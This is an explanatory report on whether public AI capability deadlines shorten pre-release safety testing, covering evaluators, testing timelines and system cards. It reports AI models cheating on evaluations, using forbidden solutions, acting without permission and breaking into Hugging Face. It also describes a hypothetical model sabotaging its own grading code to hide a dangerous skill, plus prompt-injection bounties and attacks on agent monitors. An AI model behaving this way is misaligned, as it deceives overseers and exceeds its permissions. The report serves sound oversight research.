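# Do announced capability deadlines shorten the safety testing of AI models?

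## What is tested before a model is released, and why it takes time

Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer releases an AI model to the public or uses it widely inside the company. Testers try to find out what the model could do for someone who wanted to misuse it, how it behaves when it works without supervision, and whether its safeguards hold. For the most capable models, the tests cover cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, help with biological weapons, and behaviour such as deception. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that can run to more than 200 pages.

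AI companies and governments announce deadlines for new AI capabilities. The worry is that a company will cut testing to meet a public deadline. How likely this is depends partly on what the testing involves and how much of it the company can speed up by spending more.

### Who does the testing

Developers run most of the tests themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, attributes every test to the company's own staff except where it names an outside tester, known as an external evaluator. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of work that external evaluators do for the company: running their own tests on early versions of a model, reviewing the company's methods, and, for subject experts, trying the model on tasks from their fields. One review of methods, for the downloadable model gpt-oss,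 took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its procedure.

The same few evaluators appear repeatedly in system cards. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, and its *Progress Report* (2025) adds the aim of assessing, across the industry, the risk that people lose control of such systems. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Irregular tests hacking skills, and SecureBio writes tests of virology knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. CAISI spent one week testing whether Opus 4.6 could give biology experts accurate protocols and usable ideas.

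Outside testers cannot certify a model as safe. UK AISI considers the science too young for that and describes an independent test as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses. Testers also depend on the companies for access. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Access arrangements shift from month to month. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of "embedded" evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam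 Altman, had pledged.

### The steps, and which of them can go faster

Anthropic says that while training Opus 4.6, it saved versions of the model (checkpoints, which it calls snapshots) and tested several of them. Some had the usual safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions without it, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The company's biology and cyber teams and a new team called Takeoff Intel wrote up their findings in a report, which a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised. Both documents then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks. These two decided which level of safeguards the model needed, and Anthropic released it with those safeguards. By May, the process was much the same, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which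 assigns the final determination on risk to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Such a sequence has nine steps: building the tests, eliciting the model's abilities, running the tests, grading, reading transcripts, repairing safeguards, retesting, writing the system card and deciding on release. Extra staff or computing power shortens some of them, but others have a minimum duration that more money can't reduce.

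Testers can build many tests before the model exists, and more staff makes this faster. But tests can stop being useful as models improve. Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of Cybench, a set of security problems, when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer track progress with its existing cyber tests. Replacements can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cyber test would require buying secret software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece. Some tests can't be written until someone has seen the failure they are meant to catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI built new tests from those failures.

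The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff set up access to the model and debug any unfamiliar behaviour in its interface. They then try it on a small practice set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and keeps it working through a task) and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Several people can try several scaffolds at once, but each adjustment depends on what went wrong in the previous attempt, so extra staff probably help less here than with writing tests.

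METR then launches six independent runs of every task, about 1,000 runs in all. These should finish in about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff have to restart runs. Computing power helps a great deal if the tester has enough of it, because the runs can proceed side by side. Axios reports that outside researchers often share a single access point with a usage cap. Even with enough computing power, running tests in parallel doesn't shorten the longest single run. OpenAI argues that a test is most useful when it matches the length of the runs in real use. By that reasoning, a model that will work unattended for three days needs some tests that last three days, and more time if a run fails near the end.

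Trials with human participants are harder to shorten. To test whether Opus 4.6 could help trained biologists perform at the level of world-class experts, Anthropic divided 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology into a group with the model and a group with only the internet. Participants had up to 20 hours over three days to write a detailed report, and several expert graders then assessed each one. Recruiting 40 people instead of 20 would not have made the trial any shorter.

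Organisers can shorten the trial itself, but this may make a model look less dangerous. In a separate virology trial, participants' protocols contained an average of 8.4 critical failures after two days with Claude Opus 4, 6.6 after three days with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 after four days with Opus 4.5. The models also differed, so the extra time cannot explain the whole gap, but Anthropic accepts that it may explain part of it. Because human trials and expert red teaming (attempts by specialists to draw harmful behaviour out of the model) take longer, Anthropic carried them out on an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.6. It then compared automated test scores to check that this checkpoint was about as capable as the released model.

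Grading takes longer when experts have to read a report than when a program can check the answer. Testers then review the transcripts, the full records of what the model did, because a score can mislead if the model cheated or ran out of its computing allowance. METR flags suspicious runs by machine and by hand, and several people check them. Anthropic has started to use Claude for part of this review, which turned up grading failures and two subtasks where Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions. More reviewers and more automation shorten both grading and transcript review, although Anthropic acknowledges a risk in having used the model to debug its own tests under time pressure. METR says one kind of test takes one to two weeks or more, from access to the model to the final figure.

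When testing exposes a problem, the developer has to fix the model or its safeguards, and the length of this step is the hardest to predict. OpenAI, for example, paused internal access to its long-running model. Before restoring limited access, it worked on the model's tendency to act without permission, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. More staff and computing power speed up each attempt, but nobody knows beforehand how many attempts a fix will take.

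Retesting cannot start until the repair is finished. It is also risky to recheck only the repaired fault. Anthropic found that checkpoints of the same model had different strengths, some scoring better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, which suggests that further training can change other results unintentionally. Some safeguard tests also run for a fixed time. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran a one-week live bug bounty in which outsiders tried to hijack the model through instructions hidden in material it reads.

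More writers can finish a system card faster, and some documents can be published after the launch, as Anthropic did with its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The release decision may take only a meeting, but the people in it need time to read the evidence, and interpreting it increasingly requires judgement. For example, Anthropic could rule out the next level of risk from automated AI research from scores alone if a model scored below certain thresholds. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those thresholds, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

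### What makes testing thorough

The thoroughness of testing is how much it could have found and how much it could have changed. Thoroughness has five parts, and a test can be strong on one and weak on another.

- Working time is the time in which testers could actually run and analyse tests. A team with ten days of access that reaches its usage cap every morning has much less than ten days of working time.
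- The version tested may differ from the version released. A test on a checkpoint from weeks earlier can miss an ability that later training added.
- The range of risks is the set of dangers that the tests address. Anthropic ran its own tests for biological weapons on Opus 4.6, but relied on partners to assess chemical ones.
- Depth of elicitation is how hard testers tried to bring out the model's best performance. With an experimental scaffold Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times faster, more than double its result with the standard one.
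- Room to act on results is the time left for repairs and retests. If testers find a serious flaw on the evening before launch, the company can describe it in the system card but can hardly fix it.

More time does not improve all five together. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a review by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), reports that outside evaluators given one to three weeks usually find only the obvious vulnerabilities, using existing tools. Longer windows, such as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, let them design tests for the particular model, debug them and repeat them. But the model may change so much during those weeks that the version they study is too different from the one the company releases.

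Testing that starts late, by contrast, covers the right version but leaves evaluators little room to act. Until recently, outside evaluators often received the final checkpoint shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo Research adds that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

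### From an announced date to less testing

An announced capability deadline is a public statement by a company or government that a particular AI capability or model will exist by a particular date. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's Sam Altman gave September 2026 as the date for an "intern-level" AI research assistant and March 2028 for a "legitimate AI researcher". Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reported that OpenAI had declared the first goal met and still hoped to meet the second.

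A forecast differs from a deadline because the person making it does not commit to bringing the event about. Altman's statement is a borderline case. In the copy of the article carried by Ammon News (2026), he said "we think it is plausible", which is how people phrase forecasts. But he also called the two objectives the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, and the company later reported the first as a goal it had reached, so it makes sense to count them as deadlines. An unannounced internal launch date may put more pressure on staff than any public statement, but outsiders cannot hold the company to a date they don't know. A legal due date is set by a law or regulation, and a company that misses it may face a penalty.

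The claim that announced deadlines reduce testing depends on a sequence of events. A company announces a date, and the date becomes binding, meaning that the people doing the work treat it as fixed and cut back other work to meet it. The model is late, but the release date doesn't change, so testing, which comes near the end, has to fit into the remaining time.

Each link can fail. Staff may treat the announcement as an aspiration and plan around another date. The company may interpret its goal loosely, since it decides what counts as a research intern. The model may be ready with time to spare. Or the company may delay its work. In August 2026, weeks before the intern date, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*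 (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. This is only a partial counterexample, because OpenAI paused a training run, not a release.

Even when a model is late and its release date is fixed, the company can sometimes avoid shortening the safety testing. It can put more people and computers on the steps that they would speed up, start testing on earlier checkpoints, or release the model to fewer users at first. These options no longer help when the remaining work is a three-day run, a human trial or a retest.

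Testing can also get shorter without an announced deadline. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of the weeks they used to get, and the article attributes this to the pace of development and the cost of computing. Chan thinks testing windows are short because access is voluntary. Evidence that testing was short therefore does not show that it was less thorough or that a deadline was the reason.

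## Identifying the date a lab was working to

To judge whether a deadline shortened a model's testing, a reader first has to know what the company promised and by when. Headlines are a poor guide to this. After OpenAI announced its research goals in October 2025, the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* mentioned "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. But Altman had said he would rather define an automated researcher than look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. The article also took him to mean that the public would get a research intern in 2026. But OpenAI's goal was to have one, and a company can have a model for months without releasing it.

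It is safer to start from the original recording or post, collect every later statement about the same goal, and note where the wording changes. Five questions then help the reader judge whether the date was binding.

- **Who set it?** A chief executive's remark in an interview may surprise the staff who have to meet it, while a goal that the company already used internally has probably influenced its plans. Some government dates apply to officials and not to developers. The timetable in the US Genesis Mission order of November 2025, on using AI for scientific research, gives instructions to federal agencies.
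- **What exactly is dated?** It may be a capability, a release or the adoption of AI. China's "AI Plus" targets for 2027 and 2030 concern adoption, which models already on the market can serve. The Pentagon's January 2026 instruction to field new models soon after their release starts the clock when the developer's own pre-release tests are over, so any direct time pressure falls on the military's checks.
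- **What does missing it cost?** South Korea's contest to build a sovereign foundation model (a general-purpose model made at home) has elimination rounds, so a team that is late or falls short can lose its place. A summit puts a different kind of pressure on developers. India hosted one in February 2026, and a promised home-grown model that wasn't ready would have missed a prominent launch.
- **Does it mention testing?** A company can make a date conditional on test results or reserve time for tests. If it does neither, testing has less protection when the model is late.
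- **Was it met, moved or dropped?** If the date moves whenever the work is late, it probably isn't binding. If the company meets the date, the next thing to check is how much freedom it had to decide what counted as meeting it.

### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the goals for September 2026 and March 2028 together. In a written summary, Altman called them "internal goals", which suggests they were already part of the company's planning. He also wrote "We may totally fail at this goal", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He gave transparency as his reason for publishing the goals.

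Altman named no penalty for missing either date, but a miss could still harm OpenAI indirectly. In the same summary, he said OpenAI had committed to computing capacity that would cost about $1.4 trillion in total, and that he was comfortable with this because he expected model capability and revenue to grow. If the intern had not been ready on time, investors and suppliers might have begun to doubt that growth.

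OpenAI's leaders also think that automating research will help with safety. Altman and Pachocki (2026) argue in *Built for broad benefit* that researchers will need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. Anyone who believes this has a reason to keep to the schedule even when other safety work is behind. Pachocki has also argued that the need for defensive systems is the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026) calls this argument circular in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* and points out that Pachocki also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

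The October announcement included a new safety plan alongside the roadmap, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The plan had five layers, from the model's values to the security of the system around it, but Altman did not reserve any period for testing in his summary.

OpenAI says it met the first date. In late August 2026, Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reported that Pachocki had identified Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, as the research intern. OpenAI officially confirmed this on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026), which defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

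According to The Decoder, Pachocki's original roadmap was for a system that would significantly accelerate human research, whereas OpenAI's later definition concerns the tasks the system can do. A system could meet the later definition without speeding up research very much. OpenAI gives some evidence of acceleration. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. However, the company expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

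The evidence that Astra and related models can work like an intern is also open to interpretation. In the six months before the announcement, OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. At the company's developer conference on 29 September, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead, said its models now completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). The definition allows for supervision, which human interns need too. But OpenAI also did the measuring, so it had some room to declare success without rushing a model.

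Meeting the intern goal also didn't require a release. Astra was still unreleased when Pachocki called it the research intern, and the rollout that began around the start of September was a separate decision. A deadline for an internal capability mainly puts pressure on the checks before internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model. It affects the checks before public release only if the company wants to show customers the capability at the same time. Given that summer's training pause as well, the intern goal seems to have constrained the company little, if at all.

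The goal for March 2028 is harder to define, because OpenAI has described it in different ways. In October 2025, the goal was "a true automated AI researcher". In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote of an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. By September, OpenAI was again reporting strong progress towards an automated AI researcher, which Kahn explains as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The June version would be much easier to reach, so anyone who plans to assess in 2028 whether OpenAI met its goal should decide in advance which version to use.

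OpenAI has reserved the right to miss this date. In the September post, it promised to slow or stop development of any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. That condition depends on the system's risk, but it does not specify how long testers will have to assess that risk.

According to Latent Space, Altman also estimated in an interview with *TIME* that OpenAI would declare internally by December 2026 that it had achieved AGI. As reported, this is a forecast rather than a deadline.

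### Elon Musk's dates for Grok

Elon Musk often announces dates for Grok, the models built by his company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These dates often slip. Most are release dates, so they are more directly relevant to pre-deployment testing than OpenAI's goals are.

In July 2024, Musk said xAI would release Grok 3 by the end of the year, according to VOI's *XAI Failed To Launch AI Grok 3 Model On Time*. The model came out in February 2025. Musk had been less certain about its quality. *xAI's next-gen Grok model didn't arrive on time, adding to a trend* (2025) quotes him telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that the goal was a state-of-the-art model, but "We may fail at this goal." The article mentions xAI's small team as one possible reason for the delay and notes that other labs had missed dates too.

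The schedule for Grok 4.5 was much tighter. In late May 2026, Musk announced that a model with 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had finished its main training and would be released in two to three weeks. Staff were still fine-tuning it on examples and had not yet started reinforcement learning, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog. Musk described the evaluations so far as positive, but to meet his schedule, staff would have had to finish both remaining stages of training and then test the final version within three weeks.

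The company released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, the date of Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was more than six weeks after the announcement and over three weeks later than Musk's longer estimate. The original plan is a warning sign because it left so little time for testing. But it doesn't establish how long testers had, since training may have used up the extra weeks.

Grok 5 is the most overdue of all. Musk first described the model in detail at an investment conference in November 2025, where he said that he expected it to have 6 trillion parameters and that it would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure. At the end of that year, the plan was to release it in the first quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. By August, the target had moved to the end of 2026, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models. On 10 November,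 Musk said that Grok 5 should be able to beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps in another two or three months. That estimate is for a capability rather than a release, but it points to January or February 2027. On 7 December, 凤凰网 reported that the model was still unreleased, more than eight months after the end of the first quarter.

At least part of the delay seems to come from engineering. Musk said his team had spent about six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running its models. He gave the rewrite as one reason Grok 4.8, a smaller step towards Grok 5, took longer than planned, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Grok 4.8 had only just entered reinforcement learning in November, and several versions were still in beta testing (trial use before a full release) in early December.

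So Musk's public dates constrain his company only weakly, if at all. They might still influence testing, because staff who are already late may feel more pressure to finish. Musk also now makes some of his promises to shareholders. He gave the end-of-2026 target on SpaceX's earnings call on 4 August, and missing a date announced there could have worse consequences than missing one posted on social media.

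The long wait for Grok 5 also makes it easy to overlook how often SpaceXAI releases other models. It released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within eleven weeks in the summer of 2026. Grok 4.7 was a substantial update, with a new, larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning. SpaceXAI says in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) that the model has its "best-calibrated safeguards to date". The time between the end of training and release for each of these models would be better evidence of whether SpaceXAI rushes its testing than the slipping date for Grok 5.

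xAI has been late with safety work too. After publishing an eight-page draft of its safety framework, it missed its own deadline for the final version, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. A company that misses its release dates isn't necessarily giving the extra time to safety.

### The company dates compared

The costs in this table are partly inferred, since neither company attached a formal penalty to the dates in its public statements.

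| Date | Who set it | What is dated | Cost of missing it | Testing mentioned? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research intern, September 2026 | OpenAI's leaders, as an internal goal that they made public | A capability inside the company | Possible doubts about its growth and spending plans | A safety strategy, but no testing period | Met, by OpenAI's own definition and measurements |
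| OpenAI automated researcher, March 2028 | OpenAI's leaders, as an internal goal that they made public | A capability, described in stronger and weaker forms | Possible doubts about growth; slower alignment research, in OpenAI's view | A promise to slow or stop if safeguards fall short, but no testing period | Still open |
| Grok 3, end of 2024 | Musk | A release | Mainly reputation | None in the quoted remarks | Released in February 2025 |
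| Grok 4.5, two to three weeks from late May 2026 | Musk | A release | Mainly reputation | Positive evaluations, with no details of safety tests | Released on 8 July, over three weeks late |
| Grok 5, first quarter of 2026 | Musk | A release, along with a claim to be the best model on every measure | Reputation, and later shareholders' confidence | None in the quoted remarks | Moved to the end of 2026; unreleased in early December |

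## Measuring how long testers had

Developers often describe the length of a test in a phrase such as "several weeks" or "a one-week window". These phrases are hard to compare because one period may start on the day the tester got access and another on the day work began. They also don't show whether the tester had the version that the public later got. Recording four dates for each tester of each model avoids most of the confusion.

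- First access is the day the tester could use any version of the model.
- Final access is the day the tester could use the final checkpoint or one close to it.
- The findings date is the day the tester has to hand over results. If nobody has published a due date, the day the tester sent preliminary results to the developer is a fair substitute.
- Release is the first day customers could use the model. If the developer released it in stages, note each one.

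Strictly, the testing window runs from first access to the findings date. Some sources count to the release instead, which usually makes the window look longer. The time from final access to the findings date shows how long the tester had with something like the released model. The time from the findings date to release shows how long the developer had to fix problems.

For risks that arise inside the company, the start of internal deployment matters more than the release date. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI required the models to pass alignment tests before internal use and restricted that use for an initial period.

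### METR's test of GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is a good case to practise on, because three of the four dates are easy to find. Michael Chen, writing as miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gives this timeline:

- 10 July 2025: METR received its first checkpoint.
- 1 August: METR shared preliminary results.
- 7 August: OpenAI released GPT-5.

The compilation has no date for final access. METR had 22 days (16 business days) before it shared its results, and OpenAI had another six (four business days) before the release, for a total of 28 days (20 business days). So METR had exactly the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice if the count stops at the release, or four fewer if it stops when METR shared its results.

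According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR's work spanned three weeks, which is consistent with the count to 1 August. METR used an automated monitor to review 789 of the model's runs, read some of them by hand and asked OpenAI for background on the model's training.

OpenAI had less than a week to respond to the preliminary results. Even much more time might not have helped with the risks METR was studying. METR pointed out that these risks also apply to internal use and theft of the model, so the best time to act on them would already have passed when METR got access.

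Other testers of GPT-5 had different amounts of time, so a single figure for its testing window would be misleading. FAR.AI, a research organisation, did 80 hours of red teaming in one week. Nineteen red teamers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. Two more groups spent two weeks on prompt injection (hidden-instruction attacks). OpenAI gives no dates for the tests by CAISI and UK AISI.

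GPT-5's testing was also unusual. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as "a big step forward" in judging the risk that people lose control of a model.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the restarted test

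METR published a fuller log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, it learned that it should treat the second checkpoint as final. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected almost all the results in its report after this notice. It sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report on 14 November.

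METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks. But according to its log, the preliminary report came ten days after first access, seven days after the final checkpoint arrived and only two days after the bug notice. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the published report 19 November, so staff may have kept collecting results for up to a week after the notice.

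miclchen lists only 4 and 14 November for this model. Both dates are correct, but a reader who stopped there would not know about the restart.

### The windows on record

Chen drafted the compilation with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it. Other sources support several of its figures. OpenAI confirms the three weeks for GPT-5, and the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match METR's log. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, according to a copy of its announcement on Longterm Wiki. OpenAI also confirms that SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Most of the remaining figures rest on the compilation's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports, and Chen advises readers to check the original sources.

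In the table, a dash means the source in the last column gives no date, though the developer or tester may have published one elsewhere. Where both dates are known, the length is the number of days between them, so 2 to 9 April counts as seven days.

| Model and release | Tester | First access | Final or later checkpoint | Findings or end of testing | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
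| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began in August 2022 | – | – | Not disclosed | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | – | A February 2024 checkpoint | – | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September | – | 9 September | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | – | – | Most work done in one week | miclchen |
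| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | A week before release | Tested an earlier checkpoint | – | 7 days | miclchen; Longterm Wiki |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | – | – | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July | – | 1 August | 22 days | miclchen; OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 22 September | Tested an early snapshot | – | Less than a week | miclchen |
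| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 November | 7 November | 14 November | 10 days | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 13 November (testing began) | – | – | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | – | – | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 January | 26 January (second checkpoint) | – | Shorter than the 12 days to release | miclchen |
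| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April | Two checkpoints, slightly different from the released model | 9 April | 7 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 (METR's summary) | METR | – | Final checkpoint supplied, undated | – | Not disclosed by METR | METR (2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Gray Swan (prompt injection) | – | – | – | Not disclosed for this test | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gemini models from 2 to 4 | – | – | – | – | No entry | miclchen |

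The models in the last row may have published testing windows, and their system cards are the place to look. The compilation has no entries after April 2026 and includes only models for which Chen had a specific or approximate duration.

### How the figures can mislead

Testers may have access to a model for longer than they spend working on it. CAISI had a one-week window for Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red teaming. The other days may have been spent on automated tests or setup, but this isn't clear from the quoted sentence. Hours worked are more informative when developers report them. The biologists who tested GPT-5 had three more days than FAR.AI but worked almost five times as many hours. Access can also be partial. For example, Apollo Research could read GPT-5's internal reasoning only up to a usage limit.

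A testing period counted in calendar days can include weekends. Apollo Research's first checkpoint of Opus 4.6, for example, arrived on a Saturday. Weekends may also explain why OpenAI reported 15 days for o3 and METR reported three weeks, since the two figures would agree if OpenAI was counting business days. The compilation's counts are also inconsistent by a day, which matters when the whole period is about a week. It includes the first day for GPT-5.5 (2 to 9 April, eight days) but not for o1-preview (3 to 9 September, six days).

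A tester may also spend part of the window on a version that the developer later replaces. METR ran the early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three times on each of two long programming tasks, and the later checkpoint twice. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version of GPT-5.5. Safeguards can also change late. UK AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards but could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

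Having the final version doesn't guarantee a usable result either. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that METR's estimate of how long a task it could complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

The windows in the table cover only part of the testing. A developer's own tests can go on for months. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, which shows that testing started early but not how long any one expert had. OpenAI also built several of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after training ended, so those tests had to fit into the time left before release, regardless of what access outsiders had.

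A report's date can be a poor substitute for any of the four dates. METR dates its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4 April 2025, but Anthropic released the model in February. Some of the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro may have taken place after the model's first release, because the outside groups tested a February 2024 checkpoint for several weeks and the compilation dates the model to the same month.

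Finally, the disclosed windows aren't a random sample. Many models had outside tests of undisclosed length, as miclchen points out. The bias could go either way. Evaluators have a reason to mention a short window, since it helps explain the limits of their results. METR, for example, wrote that it did its work on o3 in "only three weeks". But developers have more reason to publish a long window than an embarrassingly short one.

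### What the table can and cannot show

From September 2024 onwards, every outside test in the table with a known length took about three weeks or less, but the tests did not get steadily shorter. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, less time than most later tests took. Its testing time then grew to 22 days for GPT-5 before falling to ten days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Since GPT-5, the windows with a stated length have all been ten days or shorter. UK AISI's figures are useful because they come from one tester working with one company. It had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. The window did shorten between the last two models, but three figures are too few to establish a trend, and the table doesn't show whether the decline continued after April 2026.

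Disclosure may have gotten worse. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains a log with eight entries, while its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol has no access dates. Two documents from one evaluator are weak evidence about the industry, but without such dates outsiders cannot tell whether testing windows are shrinking.

Outside scrutiny may also be moving away from individual releases. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published two summaries of pre-release evaluations in 2026, up to early November, for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and its staff twice spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its public release.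 If other evaluators agree, testers could get less time before each release even as outside scrutiny increases overall. However, company-wide assessments would not replace a test of a new model's safeguards.

None of this shows that a deadline shortened any of the testing windows. A tester may get only a week because training ran late and the company would not move its launch, or because the tester had no staff free earlier. The model may also need less testing. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, which it had already tested at length, so ten days may have been reasonable. To begin to separate these explanations, a reader needs to know the date each model finished training and the date the company originally planned to release it.

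## Reading system cards for signs of rushed work

Companies rarely publish the date a model finished training or the launch date they first planned. A reader usually has to rely on indirect evidence of haste, and much of it is in the system card. Six signs are worth checking, from strongest to weakest:

1. The developer says outright that staff worked under time pressure.
2. A test covers only an earlier checkpoint, and nothing connects the result to the released model.
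3. The developer left out or postponed a test that it had planned.
4. Staff judgement or a survey settles a question that test scores used to settle.
5. The card came out after the model did.
6. There is no card.

The signs are ordered by how much they reveal about the testing, not by how serious the misconduct is. Publishing no card is worse for the public than publishing one that admits to time pressure, but it gives readers almost no evidence for judging the testing.

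### Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.6

Section 1.2.4.4 of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card is titled "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". In it, Anthropic discloses that staff used the model extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that sets up, runs and scores the model's own tests, to analyse results and to "fix issues under time pressure".

Anthropic names the risk that a misaligned model could influence the software that measures it. For example, a model with a reason to look less capable than it was might be asked to fix a crash in a grading program. It could repair the crash and also change a rule so that some correct answers counted as wrong. This would lower its score for a dangerous skill, and a hurried engineer might approve the fix without noticing the changed rule.

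Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it believes models trained under its current practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. But it expects the problem to grow. As models improve and "development timelines remain compressed", teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic wrote that it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but it did not describe the mitigations in that section.

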